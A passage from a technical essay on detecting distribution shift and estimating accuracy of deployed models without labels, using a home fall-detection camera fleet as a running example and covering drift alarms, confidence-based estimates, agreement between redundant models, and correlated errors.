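A Bonferroni correction would reduce each camera's permitted false alarm rate to one in two million a day. That keeps the chance of any false alarm across the fleet on a given day below 5%, but a camera would have to change drastically to trigger an alarm. The company may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged cameras that are fine. Dolin and colleagues recommend doing this with SAFFRON when tests arrive one after another and with e-BH when there are many tests at once.

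In e-BH, each camera has a score that, like the gamblers' winnings in a confidence sequence, averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. To keep the false discovery rate below 10% among 100,000 cameras, the company finds the largest number $k$ such that the top $k$ cameras all score at least $1{,}000{,}000/k$, and flags those. For example, it could flag 200 cameras that each score 5,000, but a camera flagged alone would need a score of a million. The guarantee holds even when a change in the weather affects many cameras together, as long as each score is valid on its own.

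Repeated testing also has an advantage, because small changes add up. A CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total of how far each day falls short of normal. For a count $x_t$ with a normal average of $\mu$,

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mu - k - x_t\right),$$

where the allowance $k$ stops ordinary variation from building up. A drop in the fleet's sensitivity from 90% to 70% costs only 20 alerts a day, too few to notice in a single day's total. With an allowance of 10 alerts and an alarm at 310, the chart would detect it in about four weeks on average and give a false alarm about once in two years. These figures assume that alerts vary only by chance. Weekends and holidays would add variation, and the company would have to raise the threshold and wait longer. The alarm also wouldn't identify the cause, since 20 fewer alerts could equally mean that the false alarm rate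 had improved by 1.4%.

### Judging whether a change does harm

Many changes are harmless because developers prepare for them, for example by training the model on artificially darkened images. An alarm that responds to every change will soon annoy the people who have to investigate its alerts. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore look for images for which the training data don't determine the correct verdict.

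Their method, Detectron, trains new versions of the deployed model to agree with it on the original training data and disagree with it on a batch of new, unlabelled images. Training gives one extra agreement on an old image more weight than disagreement on the whole new batch. If the new images resemble the old ones, it is hard to train a version that disagrees on them without also getting old images wrong. But if the batch shows people in wheelchairs and the training data never did, two versions could perform equally well on the old images and give opposite results for a person slumped in a wheelchair. Detectron trains up to five such versions in turn, each on the new images where the earlier ones still agreed with the deployed model. It raises an alarm if the total share of disagreements is higher than in 95% of trial runs on familiar images.

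The method is impractical for a small camera because all this training has to happen after deployment and requires the original training data. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* introduced an alarm called D3M, which replaces the retraining with random draws from a single model. It works in three stages.

The developers train the model with a last layer that computes a bell curve of plausible scores for each possible verdict, where an ordinary classifier computes a single score. The model learns the centre and width of each curve from labelled images. Its verdict for image $i$, written $\bar y_i$, is the one with the highest average probability over the curves.

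For calibration, the developers take a batch of $m$ familiar images that the model didn't train on. The software draws scores at random from the curves and converts them into verdicts, 5,000 times for each image. This gives 5,000 alternative sets of verdicts on the batch. The software then finds the set that disagrees most with the model's actual verdicts:

$$\phi = \max_{k \le 5000} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\{\hat y_i^{(k)} \neq \bar y_i\},$$

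where $\hat y_i^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th alternative verdict on image $i$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two verdicts differ. It repeats this with 1,000 random batches to learn how large $\phi$ normally gets.

After deployment, the software calculates $\phi$ for $m$ new images in the same way and raises an alarm if the value is in the top 10% of the calibration values. Suppose $\phi$ was below 24% in nine out of ten calibration batches of 50 images. A new batch of 50 with 15 disagreements, or 30%, would trigger an alarm.

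The D3M team tested it on two sets of images where they knew the model's accuracy had dropped. Camelyon17 contains images of lymph-node tissue, and the model had trained on images from three hospitals before it received images from another. CIFAR-10.1 contains newer small photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, gathered in a similar way, so the change is subtle. The table gives the share of batches that set off an alarm. For D3M, the figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten complete runs.

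| Images in batch | Black-box shift detection | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, 10 | 16% | 97% | 89% ± 20 |
| Camelyon17, 20 | 38% | 100% | 93% ± 5 |
| Camelyon17, 50 | 87% | 96% | 99% ± 2 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 10 | 7% | 37% | 40% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 20 | 5% | 54% | 45% ± 10 |
| CIFAR-10.1, 50 | 12% | 83% | 74% ± 12 |

Both newer methods are clearly better than black-box shift detection on small batches, but the comparison favours D3M because it was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%. The figures for the other two methods match those Ginsberg and colleagues obtained with a rate of 5%. Their second version of Detectron, which measures how uncertain the group of models is, detected 92% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches of 50.

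D3M's results also vary widely between training runs. On a table of heart-disease patients, it detected the shift in 69% of batches of 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 33 points, so a company that trains its model once could end up with a good alarm or a poor one. With batches of 200, it detected the shift at least 99% of the time in all three tests. But the team chose D3M's settings partly for their high detection rates on the same shifts used in the test, and counted only runs whose false alarm rate on familiar data stayed below 10%. A company can check the false alarm rate in advance, but it can't tune the settings on a shift that hasn't happened yet.

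There is some evidence that D3M ignores harmless changes, as intended. A model that predicted deaths among hospital patients lost little accuracy in the years after its training, and D3M seldom raised an alarm.

The mathematical guarantees for D3M apply to an idealised version with two possible verdicts. They assume that the relation between image and truth stays the same, so they don't cover concept shift. A rise in disagreement also implies lower accuracy only if it is large enough relative to the size of the shift and the model's original error. If the model was poor to begin with, its variants may already disagree so much on familiar images that new images don't increase the disagreement. The alarm may then rarely detect the loss of accuracy, however many images it receives. Unlike separately built models, the variants all come from one model and one set of training data, so they may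 share a blind spot.

In the fall-detection fleet, only about one in 28,800 random batches of 50 images would include a fall. An alarm would therefore mostly reflect how the model handles empty and quiet rooms. The company could run D3M on the 14,400 images a day that its risk score marks as suspicious, if it selects the calibration images the same way.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A company may want an estimate of accuracy as well as an alarm. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. If $q_i$ is the probability the model gives to its own verdict on image $i$, the estimated accuracy on $n$ images is

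$$\hat A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i .$$

This is correct if the model is well calibrated. Developers can use labelled images to adjust its confidences until they match its accuracy, but the two often stop matching when the inputs change.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), relies less on the exact confidences. It uses labelled reference images to set a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new images above the same threshold is the estimate of the model's accuracy on them.

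An invented example shows how both can fail. The pipeline's first model detects whether anyone is in the room and is right on 900 of 1,000 reference images. The rooms then get darker in winter. The company can see the model's confidence scores on 1,000 new images, but not the last column.

| Stated confidence | Reference images | Of these, right | New images | Of these, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
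| 0.98 | 600 | 588 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.84 | 300 | 252 | 300 | 210 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 60 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 710 |

On the reference images, the model is perfectly calibrated, so average confidence correctly estimates accuracy at 90%, as does ATC with any threshold between 0.60 and 0.84. On the new images, true accuracy is 71%, but average confidence gives 86.2% and ATC gives 80%. The model has become overconfident, since it is right on only 80% of the images where its confidence is 0.98. ATC's estimate is closer because it counts every image below the threshold as an error, but it cannot detect errors made with high confidence.

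In the worst case, confidence rises as accuracy falls. If dust covers the lens, the model may report an empty room with a confidence of 0.99 every minute, and both estimates will improve. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures how evenly a model's verdicts are spread over the possible answers, so a sudden run of "empty" verdicts would stand out. The paper notes that such combined measures can work poorly when one answer is far more common than the others. This may be a problem for the fleet, because nearly all of its final verdicts are "no fall".

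In Garg and colleagues' experiments, ATC did much better than average confidence. On new photographs of familiar objects from ImageNet, a large image collection, its best version was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. Errors were far larger when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties within the known categories. In one such test, with 26 categories of non-living things, ATC was off by 18 points and average confidence by 30. Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC works in a simple model where the proportions of two groups change but the images within each group don't. In the fleet, that would correspond to dim homes becoming more common, not dimmer.

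Average confidence can also misestimate accuracy when some verdicts are much rarer than others. Suppose the first model labels 900 images "empty" with an average confidence of 0.92 and 100 images "person" with an average of 0.72, and is right 90% of the time in both groups. The overall average is 0.90, so the model looks perfectly calibrated. If residents then spend more time at home and the verdicts split evenly, average confidence falls to 0.82 although accuracy is still 90%.

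In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) address this with a tool called MOVAL, which calibrates each class separately. A common way to calibrate a model is to divide its scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If a model has two possible verdicts and their scores differ by 4, a temperature of 1 gives a confidence of 0.98, and a temperature of 2 gives 0.88. MOVAL uses labelled images to find a temperature for each class, and can combine several measures of confidence. In tests on six tasks, its estimation error for real-world classification was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods. Li and colleagues mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as a software upgrade on a mammography machine, and give less attention to changes in what the images show.

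MOVAL can also estimate sensitivity. The general idea is to add up the model's probabilities of a fall, $p_i$, over the alerts and divide by their sum over all images:

$$\hat s = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{alerts}} p_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} p_i}.$$

For the fleet, this would require extremely good calibration. Only one silent verdict in 14.4 million is a missed fall, so the model's average probability of a fall for silent verdicts should be just as small. If the average were one in a million, the formula would give 144 missed falls a day instead of 10, and estimated sensitivity would be 38% instead of 90%, even if the probabilities for the alerts were perfect. The company would need tens of millions of labels to check a probability that small, and it was trying to avoid that labeling.

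### Why every estimate needs an assumption

Better software can't remove this difficulty altogether. For a model that gives verdict $f(x)$ on image $x$, the error rate on new images is

$$\text{error} = \sum_x P_{\text{new}}(x)\; P_{\text{new}}\big(Y \neq f(x) \mid x\big).$$

Unlabelled images can reveal a change in the inputs, but accuracy also depends on how images relate to their correct labels. Garg and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the model, its new accuracy can be determined only if the old labelled data, the new images and the assumptions about the shift together leave a single possible relation between images and correct labels. If two relations fit, some model will have a different accuracy under each, but any method that uses only the images would give the same estimate for both.

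A simple bedroom camera illustrates the argument. It sees either a lump under the covers or a flat bed, and reports a person whenever it sees a lump. On 1,000 labelled reference images, it makes 200 mistakes:

| | Lump | Flat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in bed | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Bed empty | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

In January, 720 of 1,000 unlabelled images show a lump. If this is covariate shift, a lump still means an empty bed one time in four, and a flat bed still hides a person one time in eight. The company can then reweight its old mistakes by how much more or less common each kind of image has become:

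$$150 \times \frac{720}{600} + 50 \times \frac{280}{400} = 180 + 35 = 215 \text{ mistakes.}$$

If it is label shift, people are simply in bed more often. An occupied bed still shows a lump 90% of the time and an empty one 30%, so 700 occupied beds and 300 empty ones would account for the 720 lumps. The company would then reweight by the truth instead of the image:

$$50 \times \frac{700}{500} + 150 \times \frac{300}{500} = 70 + 90 = 160 \text{ mistakes.}$$

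There is also a third possibility, that residents have put thick winter duvets on their beds. If 470 of 500 occupied beds and 250 of 500 empty ones now show a lump, that also makes 720, and the camera makes 280 mistakes. The error rate has therefore risen slightly, fallen or risen sharply, and the images are the same in each case. (Garg and colleagues give a similar example with bell curves to show that no method can be right under both covariate and label shift.)

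Collecting a million more images would measure the share of lumps more precisely, but wouldn't help choose between the explanations. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about a related problem, and adds that guarantees are still possible if the auditor can justify an assumption that links the old data to the new. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that most methods assume the relation between image and truth hasn't changed. It addresses cases where the population and the quality of the data change together, as would happen if a fleet gained new customers in the same month as a faulty software update.

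A few labels can help distinguish between explanations that even a million unlabelled images can't separate. If reviewers labelled 100 of the January lumps, they would find about 25 empty beds under covariate shift, 12 or 13 under label shift, and 35 if duvets were the cause. That sample would usually be enough to tell label shift from the duvets, but 25 and 35 are close enough that chance could lead reviewers to confuse covariate shift with the duvets.

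### What a camera can compute and send

Most of these checks need only a few numbers from each home. A camera can sort a day's brightness values into 20 ranges and send the count for each. The company adds up the counts from all homes and compares the totals with a reference. This loses only the detail within each range. The camera can also send its number of alerts, its average confidence and the share of verdicts above an ATC threshold, which the company sets in advance using labelled images.

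D3M also suits a camera because it needs no training data or retraining after calibration. But 50 images of one bedroom are much more alike than the 50 varied images in a calibration batch, so the 10% false alarm rate wouldn't hold for a single camera. The company could instead spread each batch over 50 homes. Each camera would process one image and send 625 bytes, with one bit for each of the 5,000 alternative verdicts: 1 if it differed from the actual verdict, 0 if it didn't. The company would add up the bits from the 50 homes for each alternative and look for the largest total.

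Even summary numbers can reveal something about a household. Hourly brightness, for example, shows when somebody switches on a light at night. A daily total reveals less, but it could also hide a fault that occurs only after dark.

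## What disagreement between redundant models shows

Before a camera deletes an image, a second model could judge it. If one model reports a fall and the other doesn't, at least one of them is wrong, and the company can know this without anyone labeling the image. The software can then raise an alarm, defer the decision to something slower, such as a larger model or a phone call to the home, or log the disagreement so staff can track how often the models disagree.

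Suppose the fleet's second model catches 80% of falls and has the same false alarm rate as the first, one in 100,000. If the two models make their mistakes independently, an average day looks like this:

| | Both report a fall | Only the first does | Only the second does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fall | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| No fall | 0.01 | 1,440 | 1,440 | 143,997,020 |

The first model misses 10 falls a day, and 8 of them are among the 1,448 images where only the second model reports a fall. A reviewer could check all of those images in 24 minutes, whereas randomly searching the images where the first model reports no fall takes about 4,000 hours per missed fall. If nobody may see the images, the company could phone the 1,448 homes instead, an average of one call per home every 69 days. The 2 falls that both models miss still raise no alarm. In practice, both models would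 probably miss more than 2, because a person hidden behind a bed is hard for any model to see.

### Repeats, copies and separately built models

The easiest way to get a second verdict is to run the same model again. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer each time, so a repeat is useful only if something varies, such as when the software shifts the image slightly or the model generates its words partly at random. Repeats can then filter out random mistakes. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model with a 20% chance of falsely reporting each of 80 objects. On average, one run would contain 16 false reports, but only 0.64 would appear in all of three runs. Repeats can't filter out a mistake the model makes every time, such as mistaking a particular rug for a person.

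Developers can also train several copies of a model on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random starting point or the order of the training images. On familiar data, two such copies agree about as often as each is correct, according to *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024). Two copies that are each right 90% of the time would therefore disagree on about 10% of images. If there were only two possible verdicts and the models made errors independently, they would disagree on 18%, so the copies share many of their mistakes. The alternative verdicts in D3M, which all come from one model, have a similar weakness.

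Separately built models differ in design, training data or maker, so they are more likely to make different mistakes, but they also cost more to build and run. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, looked for a way to avoid running all of them. They measured how far image models agree by comparing which 50 reference images each model treats as most similar to a new one. They then trained a small extra network to predict that agreement from a single model's embedding. Across six models, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.70 to 0.77, so the prediction captured roughly half the variation. A camera could use the prediction to choose which images to send to a second model, although two models can represent an image differently and still give the same result.

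For cameras that produce a sentence instead of a yes or no, auditors could run the first model's answer through the second model and measure the probability it assigns to each word. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports that low probabilities predict wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty does. The tests covered general knowledge, trivia and school mathematics, all in text, so it is uncertain how well the method would work for descriptions of a room.

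A disagreement may also mean that the image is ambiguous. In a competition to find unsupported statements in image descriptions, *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026) found that different models tended to disagree where human annotators also disagreed. If two people can't agree whether a man slid off a chair or sat down on the floor, the company may need a clearer definition of a fall more than it needs a better model.

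### Calculating accuracy from agreement

With three models and some strong assumptions, agreement rates alone are enough to calculate how accurate each model is. Suppose three models decide whether anyone is in the room. Each is equally likely to be wrong about an occupied room and an empty one, and their mistakes are independent given the truth. If models $i$ and $j$ have accuracies $p_i$ and $p_j$, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

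$$a_{ij} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j).$$

Let models A, B and C be right 90%, 80% and 85% of the time. A and B then agree on 74% of images, A and C on 78%, and B and C on 71%. To work backwards from those three rates, the auditor can rewrite the formula as $2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1)$ and solve for A's accuracy:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{AB}-1)(2a_{AC}-1)}{2a_{BC}-1}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.56}{0.42}}\right) = 0.9.$$

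The same calculation gives 80% for B and 85% for C. Models that were right only 10%, 20% and 15% of the time would agree with each other just as often, so the auditor also has to assume that the models do better than chance.

Fall detectors make the two kinds of mistake at very different rates, so each model has both a sensitivity $s_i$ and a false alarm rate $f_i$. With base rate $b$, the share of images on which all three models report a fall is

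$$b\,s_1 s_2 s_3 + (1-b)\,f_1 f_2 f_3,$$

and similar formulas give the other seven combinations of verdicts. The eight shares add up to 1, so they provide seven independent numbers, enough to solve for the seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene published a general method in 1979 for any number of judges and possible answers. It starts from a guess at the truth, such as the majority verdict, and uses it to estimate each judge's error rates. It then makes a new guess that gives reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

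Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two diagnostic tests can be enough to estimate both tests' error rates without knowing who is ill, if doctors apply both tests to two groups of patients with different base rates. Each group supplies three independent numbers, giving six in total for six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two false alarm rates. The fleet could use private homes and care homes as its two groups. But the method assumes that each test works equally well in both groups, and a model may miss more falls in rooms full of wheelchairs and hoists.

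If carers follow up the alerts from both fall detectors, the company can use a simpler calculation. On an average day, the first model catches 90 falls and the second catches 80, including 72 that both catch. If the models' misses are independent, the second model's 80 falls are a fair sample for testing the first. The first model caught 72 of those 80, so its sensitivity is 90%, and the total number of falls is $90 \times 80 / 72 = 100$. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way from two rounds of trapping. Confirmed alerts from only one model always give a sensitivity of 100%, because they include only falls that the model caught. If the two models tend to miss the same falls, however, the calculation will underestimate the number of missed falls.

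### A pattern that can replace independence

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate accuracy from agreement without assuming that models make independent mistakes. They compared hundreds of neural networks on old and new data. On many datasets, when they plotted each model's accuracy on the new data against its accuracy on the old, the points lay almost on a straight line, so one could be predicted from the other. In those cases, when they plotted agreement between pairs of models the same way, the points lay on nearly the same line.

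The line is straight only after a change of scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. With $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, it is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy}) + b.$$

Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an auditor can run several models on old and new images, fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreement between each pair, and use each model's known accuracy on the old images to estimate its accuracy on the new ones. For CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of small photographs also used in the work on D3M, the agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. A model that was right on 95% of the old photographs should therefore be right on 88.6% of the new ones. The line fitted to the models' real accuracies gives 87.9%.

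The pattern held on eight of the ten collections in the main comparison. A refined version of the method had an average error of at most 2.1 percentage points on seven of those eight and 3.9 points on the eighth. Treating the agreement rate as the accuracy gave errors of 2.6 to 9.0 points. The method requires at least three models, but these can be versions saved during a single training run, which gave average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points in two tests.

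It was less accurate on Camelyon17, the lymph-node images from different hospitals, and on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs from cameras in new places, with an average error of about 5 points on each. The agreement rates were visibly scattered around the line, which would have given an auditor some warning. Still, iWildCam is the collection most like the home-camera fleet, since both have fixed cameras, new locations and unfamiliar backgrounds. Average confidence did slightly better on iWildCam, with an error of 4.5 points.

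In Baek and colleagues' tests, agreement and accuracy followed the same line only for neural networks, and it is unclear why they should. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten label-free methods, including this one and ATC, using 1,444 models and 29 collections. Most ranked performance well when the change was artificial, but they generally failed on natural changes such as new camera locations. Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy wouldn't show how many falls a system misses.

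### Alarms based on logic alone

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes a method that only checks whether the models' verdicts could be compatible with a required level of accuracy. It requires no assumption about how the models' mistakes are related.

Suppose two models examine the same 100 images, and one reports a person in 60 of them and the other in 30. The company requires each model to be right on at least 80% of the images with a person and 80% of those without. Let $Q$ be the unknown number of images that really show a person. The model with 60 reports can have at most $Q$ correct ones, plus false ones on 20% of the empty rooms:

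$$60 \le Q + 0.2\,(100-Q), \quad\text{so}\quad Q \ge 50.$$

The model with 30 reports must have found at least 80% of the people:

$$0.8\,Q \le 30, \quad\text{so}\quad Q \le 37.5.$$

No value of $Q$ satisfies both, so at least one model falls short of the requirement.

Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to two graders, one of them an AI model, who had compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and could prefer either answer or call a tie. One grader chose the three options 5, 10 and 10 times, and the other chose them 4, 18 and 3 times. There are 351 ways to divide 25 correct answers among the three options, and in all of them at least one grader was less than 50% accurate on some option. Human experts' votes confirmed the problem, since one grader was right on only one of the seven ties. But the totals were enough to prove only that some accuracy was below about 46%, while that grader's accuracy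 on ties was 14%.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that the alarm never goes off without cause if every item has a correct answer. The alarm can't identify which model is at fault, though, and it doesn't go off when models agree on the same wrong answers. Comparing only totals also misses some obvious failures. If two models each report a person in 50 of 100 images but never in the same ones, their totals match. Comparing their answers image by image would show that exactly one model is right about each image, so their accuracies average 50%.

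In the fleet, the company could require at least 80% sensitivity and, separately, at most one false alarm per 100,000 non-falls. If one model raised 3,000 alerts a day and another raised 1,000, they could not both meet those limits. But if each model caught only 10 of the day's 100 falls and raised 1,450 alerts, the totals would be consistent with the limits and the alarm would not go off.

### Five models monitor a brain-scan detector

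Hospitals often buy AI tools that give them results but no access to the underlying model. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tested whether other models could monitor one such tool on each scan. The tool was a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale.

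The Ensembled Monitoring Model consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 public scans to do the same job as the detector. It counts how many of the five agree with the detector. The test set was 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed.

| | All five agree with the detector | At least one disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Detector right | 1,479 | 848 |
| Detector wrong | 138 | 454 |

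When all five models agreed, the detector was wrong on 9% of scans, compared with 35% when at least one disagreed. Disagreement therefore helps predict errors, but flagging every scan with a disagreement would flag 45% of scans, and the detector was right on most of those. In the 138 scans where all five agreed and the detector was wrong, the bleed was usually extremely subtle, or something else in the scan looked very much like a bleed.

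Fang and colleagues also divide these counts into positive and negative cases. Their figures match the 1,315 bleeds only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's output, not to whether there was actually a bleed. On that reading, the detector missed 532 bleeds, and in 117 of those cases all five models agreed that there was no bleed. Fang and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors false confidence.

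To limit the number of flags, they chose different thresholds for the two verdicts. A "bleed" verdict counted as doubtful if at most two of the five models agreed, and a "no bleed" verdict only if none did. They assumed a radiologist would always be right, and calculated the effect of sending the doubtful cases to one at base rates of 30%, 15% and 5%, which roughly cover the range in different parts of the hospital.

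For "bleed" verdicts, the review improved accuracy at every base rate, by 38% in relative terms at the lowest, with few unnecessary checks. The result for "no bleed" verdicts was much less encouraging:

| Base rate | Relative gain in accuracy | Unnecessary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

As bleeds become rarer, the models have fewer missed ones to find but still flag correct verdicts. The base rate for the home cameras, one in 1.44 million, is far lower than any hospital's. The same method could help there only if the second model very rarely reported a fall that hadn't happened.

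The monitor generally improved as the number of networks rose from one to four. With a fifth, one measure of how well it detected errors levelled off, but the other kept improving. For an open-source detector that Fang and colleagues also tested, both measures kept improving. The monitor needs no labels once it is running, but building it required thousands of labelled scans. The seller hasn't disclosed the commercial detector's training data, so the detector and its monitor may have learned from some of the same scans.

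### A second model checks GPT-6.1's clicks

Shi, Gan and Jiang compared running the same model again with running a different model. They used OpenAI's GPT-6.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.8. In each of 260 tasks, a model received a screenshot and an instruction, and had to click on the right screen element. A click outside that element counted as a miss.

For each task, the software compared the model's click with a second one, either from the same model or from the cheapest of the others. It flagged the task if the two points were farther apart than 1.5% of the screenshot's longer side, which is 30 pixels on a screenshot 2,000 pixels wide.

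| Model | Second click from | Tasks flagged | Misses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.1 | 4.2% | 17% |
| GPT-6.1 | Gemini 3.8 | 14.2% | 61% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | 8.9% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 | 21.5% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Gemini 3.8 | 9.6% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.8 | Sonnet 5.5 | 21.5% | 52% |

GPT-6.1 missed 23 times. A repeat call to GPT-6.1 flagged 11 tasks and caught 4 of the misses, while Gemini 3.8 flagged 37 and caught 14. In both cases, a little over a third of the flags were correct. Gemini 3.8 missed three times as often as GPT-6.1 when it did the task itself, so a weaker model can still be a useful check on a stronger one.

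Part of Gemini 3.8's advantage over the repeat call comes from flagging more tasks. Shi and colleagues therefore adjusted the distance threshold until both checks flagged about 7% of tasks. Gemini 3.8 then caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 misses, and the repeat call caught 6. This gap was much smaller than before the adjustment, and with so few misses it could be partly due to chance.

Repeat calls did badly because in 83% of GPT-6.1's misses, its second click landed close to the first. Gemini 3.8 clicked near the same wrong point in 39% of those misses, so comparing the two models could not detect them. Both checks worked better when each model first chose an area and then clicked again on an enlarged view of it. A repeat call then caught 50% of GPT-6.1's remaining misses, and comparison with Gemini 3.8 caught 70%.

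### Why the outputs can't settle a disagreement

Suppose that in two homes, the fleet's first model reports "no fall" and its second reports "fall", and each model's confidence is the same in both homes. In one home, somebody is lying on the floor. In the other, a dressing gown has slid off a chair. A rule that uses only these outputs must treat the two homes alike, so whichever model's verdict it accepts, it will be wrong in one of them.

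Shi and colleagues turned this into a general proof. If two situations produce the same outputs with the same probabilities, any rule based on those outputs, even one that uses chance, accepts a given report equally often in both. If the report is acceptable in only one of the situations, a rule that accepts it 95% of the time there also accepts it 95% of the time in the other. The same argument applies to choosing the more accurate of two reports.

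The proof also covers situations that are almost indistinguishable. Suppose two situations differ only in that one has a person on the floor, and each run of a model has at most a 1% chance of detecting that person, whatever the earlier runs reported. After $K$ runs, the rule's chance of accepting the report can differ between the two situations by at most $K$ percentage points, so running the same model a few more times barely helps.

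This doesn't contradict the formula that recovers accuracies of 90%, 80% and 85% from agreement rates. The formula works because it assumes that the models make independent mistakes and are better than chance, which rules out the other situations that would produce the same outputs. The verdicts alone can't prove those assumptions.

A company can still choose between conflicting reports in a way that works well on average. On 600 further click tasks, GPT-6.1 missed 82 when it used the enlarged view, and a simple vote among three models missed 74. Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 3.8 score the three models' proposed clicks and compare the leading ones when they disagreed, which reduced the misses to 56. They could tell this worked because they knew the correct answer to every task.

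## Mistakes that redundant models share

Comparing two models exposes a mistake only if just one of them makes it. When both give the same wrong verdict, the result is a false agreement. How often false agreements occur depends on each model's error rate and on the error correlation, which measures how much more often the models are wrong on the same inputs than they would be by chance.

### What correlation costs

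Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the rate of false agreement from the two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation $r$:

$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models have error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are uncorrelated, they are both wrong in a fraction $p_1p_2$ of cases. When each is wrong in 10% of cases, both are wrong in 1%. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors raises that to 3.7%, so disagreement between the models exposes 63% of the first one's errors instead of 90%.

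In the fall-detection fleet, the first model misses 10% of falls and the second misses 20%. The table applies the formula to one day's 100 falls. The last column shows the first model's estimated sensitivity, calculated as before from the share of the second model's confirmed falls that the first also caught. Its true sensitivity is 90% in every row.

| Error correlation | Falls both models miss | First model's misses exposed | Estimated sensitivity |
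|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 of 10 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 5.6 | 4.4 of 10 | 94.5% |
| 0.67 | 10 | 0 of 10 | 100% |

The correlation here can't exceed 0.67, because the models can't share more misses than the better one makes. The first model looks better the more misses they share.

Correlation makes the biggest difference when errors are rare. Suppose the company tries to reduce false alarms by sending an alert only when both models report a fall. If the models' false alarms were independent, the fleet would have a shared one about every 69 days. With a correlation of 0.3, it would have 432 a day. As the models' error rates fall, the product of those rates shrinks much faster than the term containing $r$, which shrinks only in proportion to the rates.

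The calculation that recovers three models' accuracies from their agreement rates goes wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, models A, B and C were right 90%, 80% and 85% of the time. Suppose A and B now share some mistakes, with a correlation of 0.25, so that they agree on 80% of images instead of 74%. Nothing else changes. The estimate for A becomes

$$p_A = \frac{1}{2}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times 0.56}{0.42}}\right) \approx 0.947.$$

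A's estimated accuracy rises from 90% to about 95%, and B's from 80% to 84%, although neither model has improved. C's errors are still independent of the others', but its estimated accuracy falls from 85% to 81%.

### Programs that people wrote separately

Engineers faced this problem long before neural networks became common. Some hoped to make software safer by having several people write the same program independently and choosing among the outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random test cases.

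Each program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed at once. The programmers had worked separately but still made some of the same mistakes. For example, more than one assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, but the results can differ when a computer keeps a limited number of digits.

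### Measurements on language models

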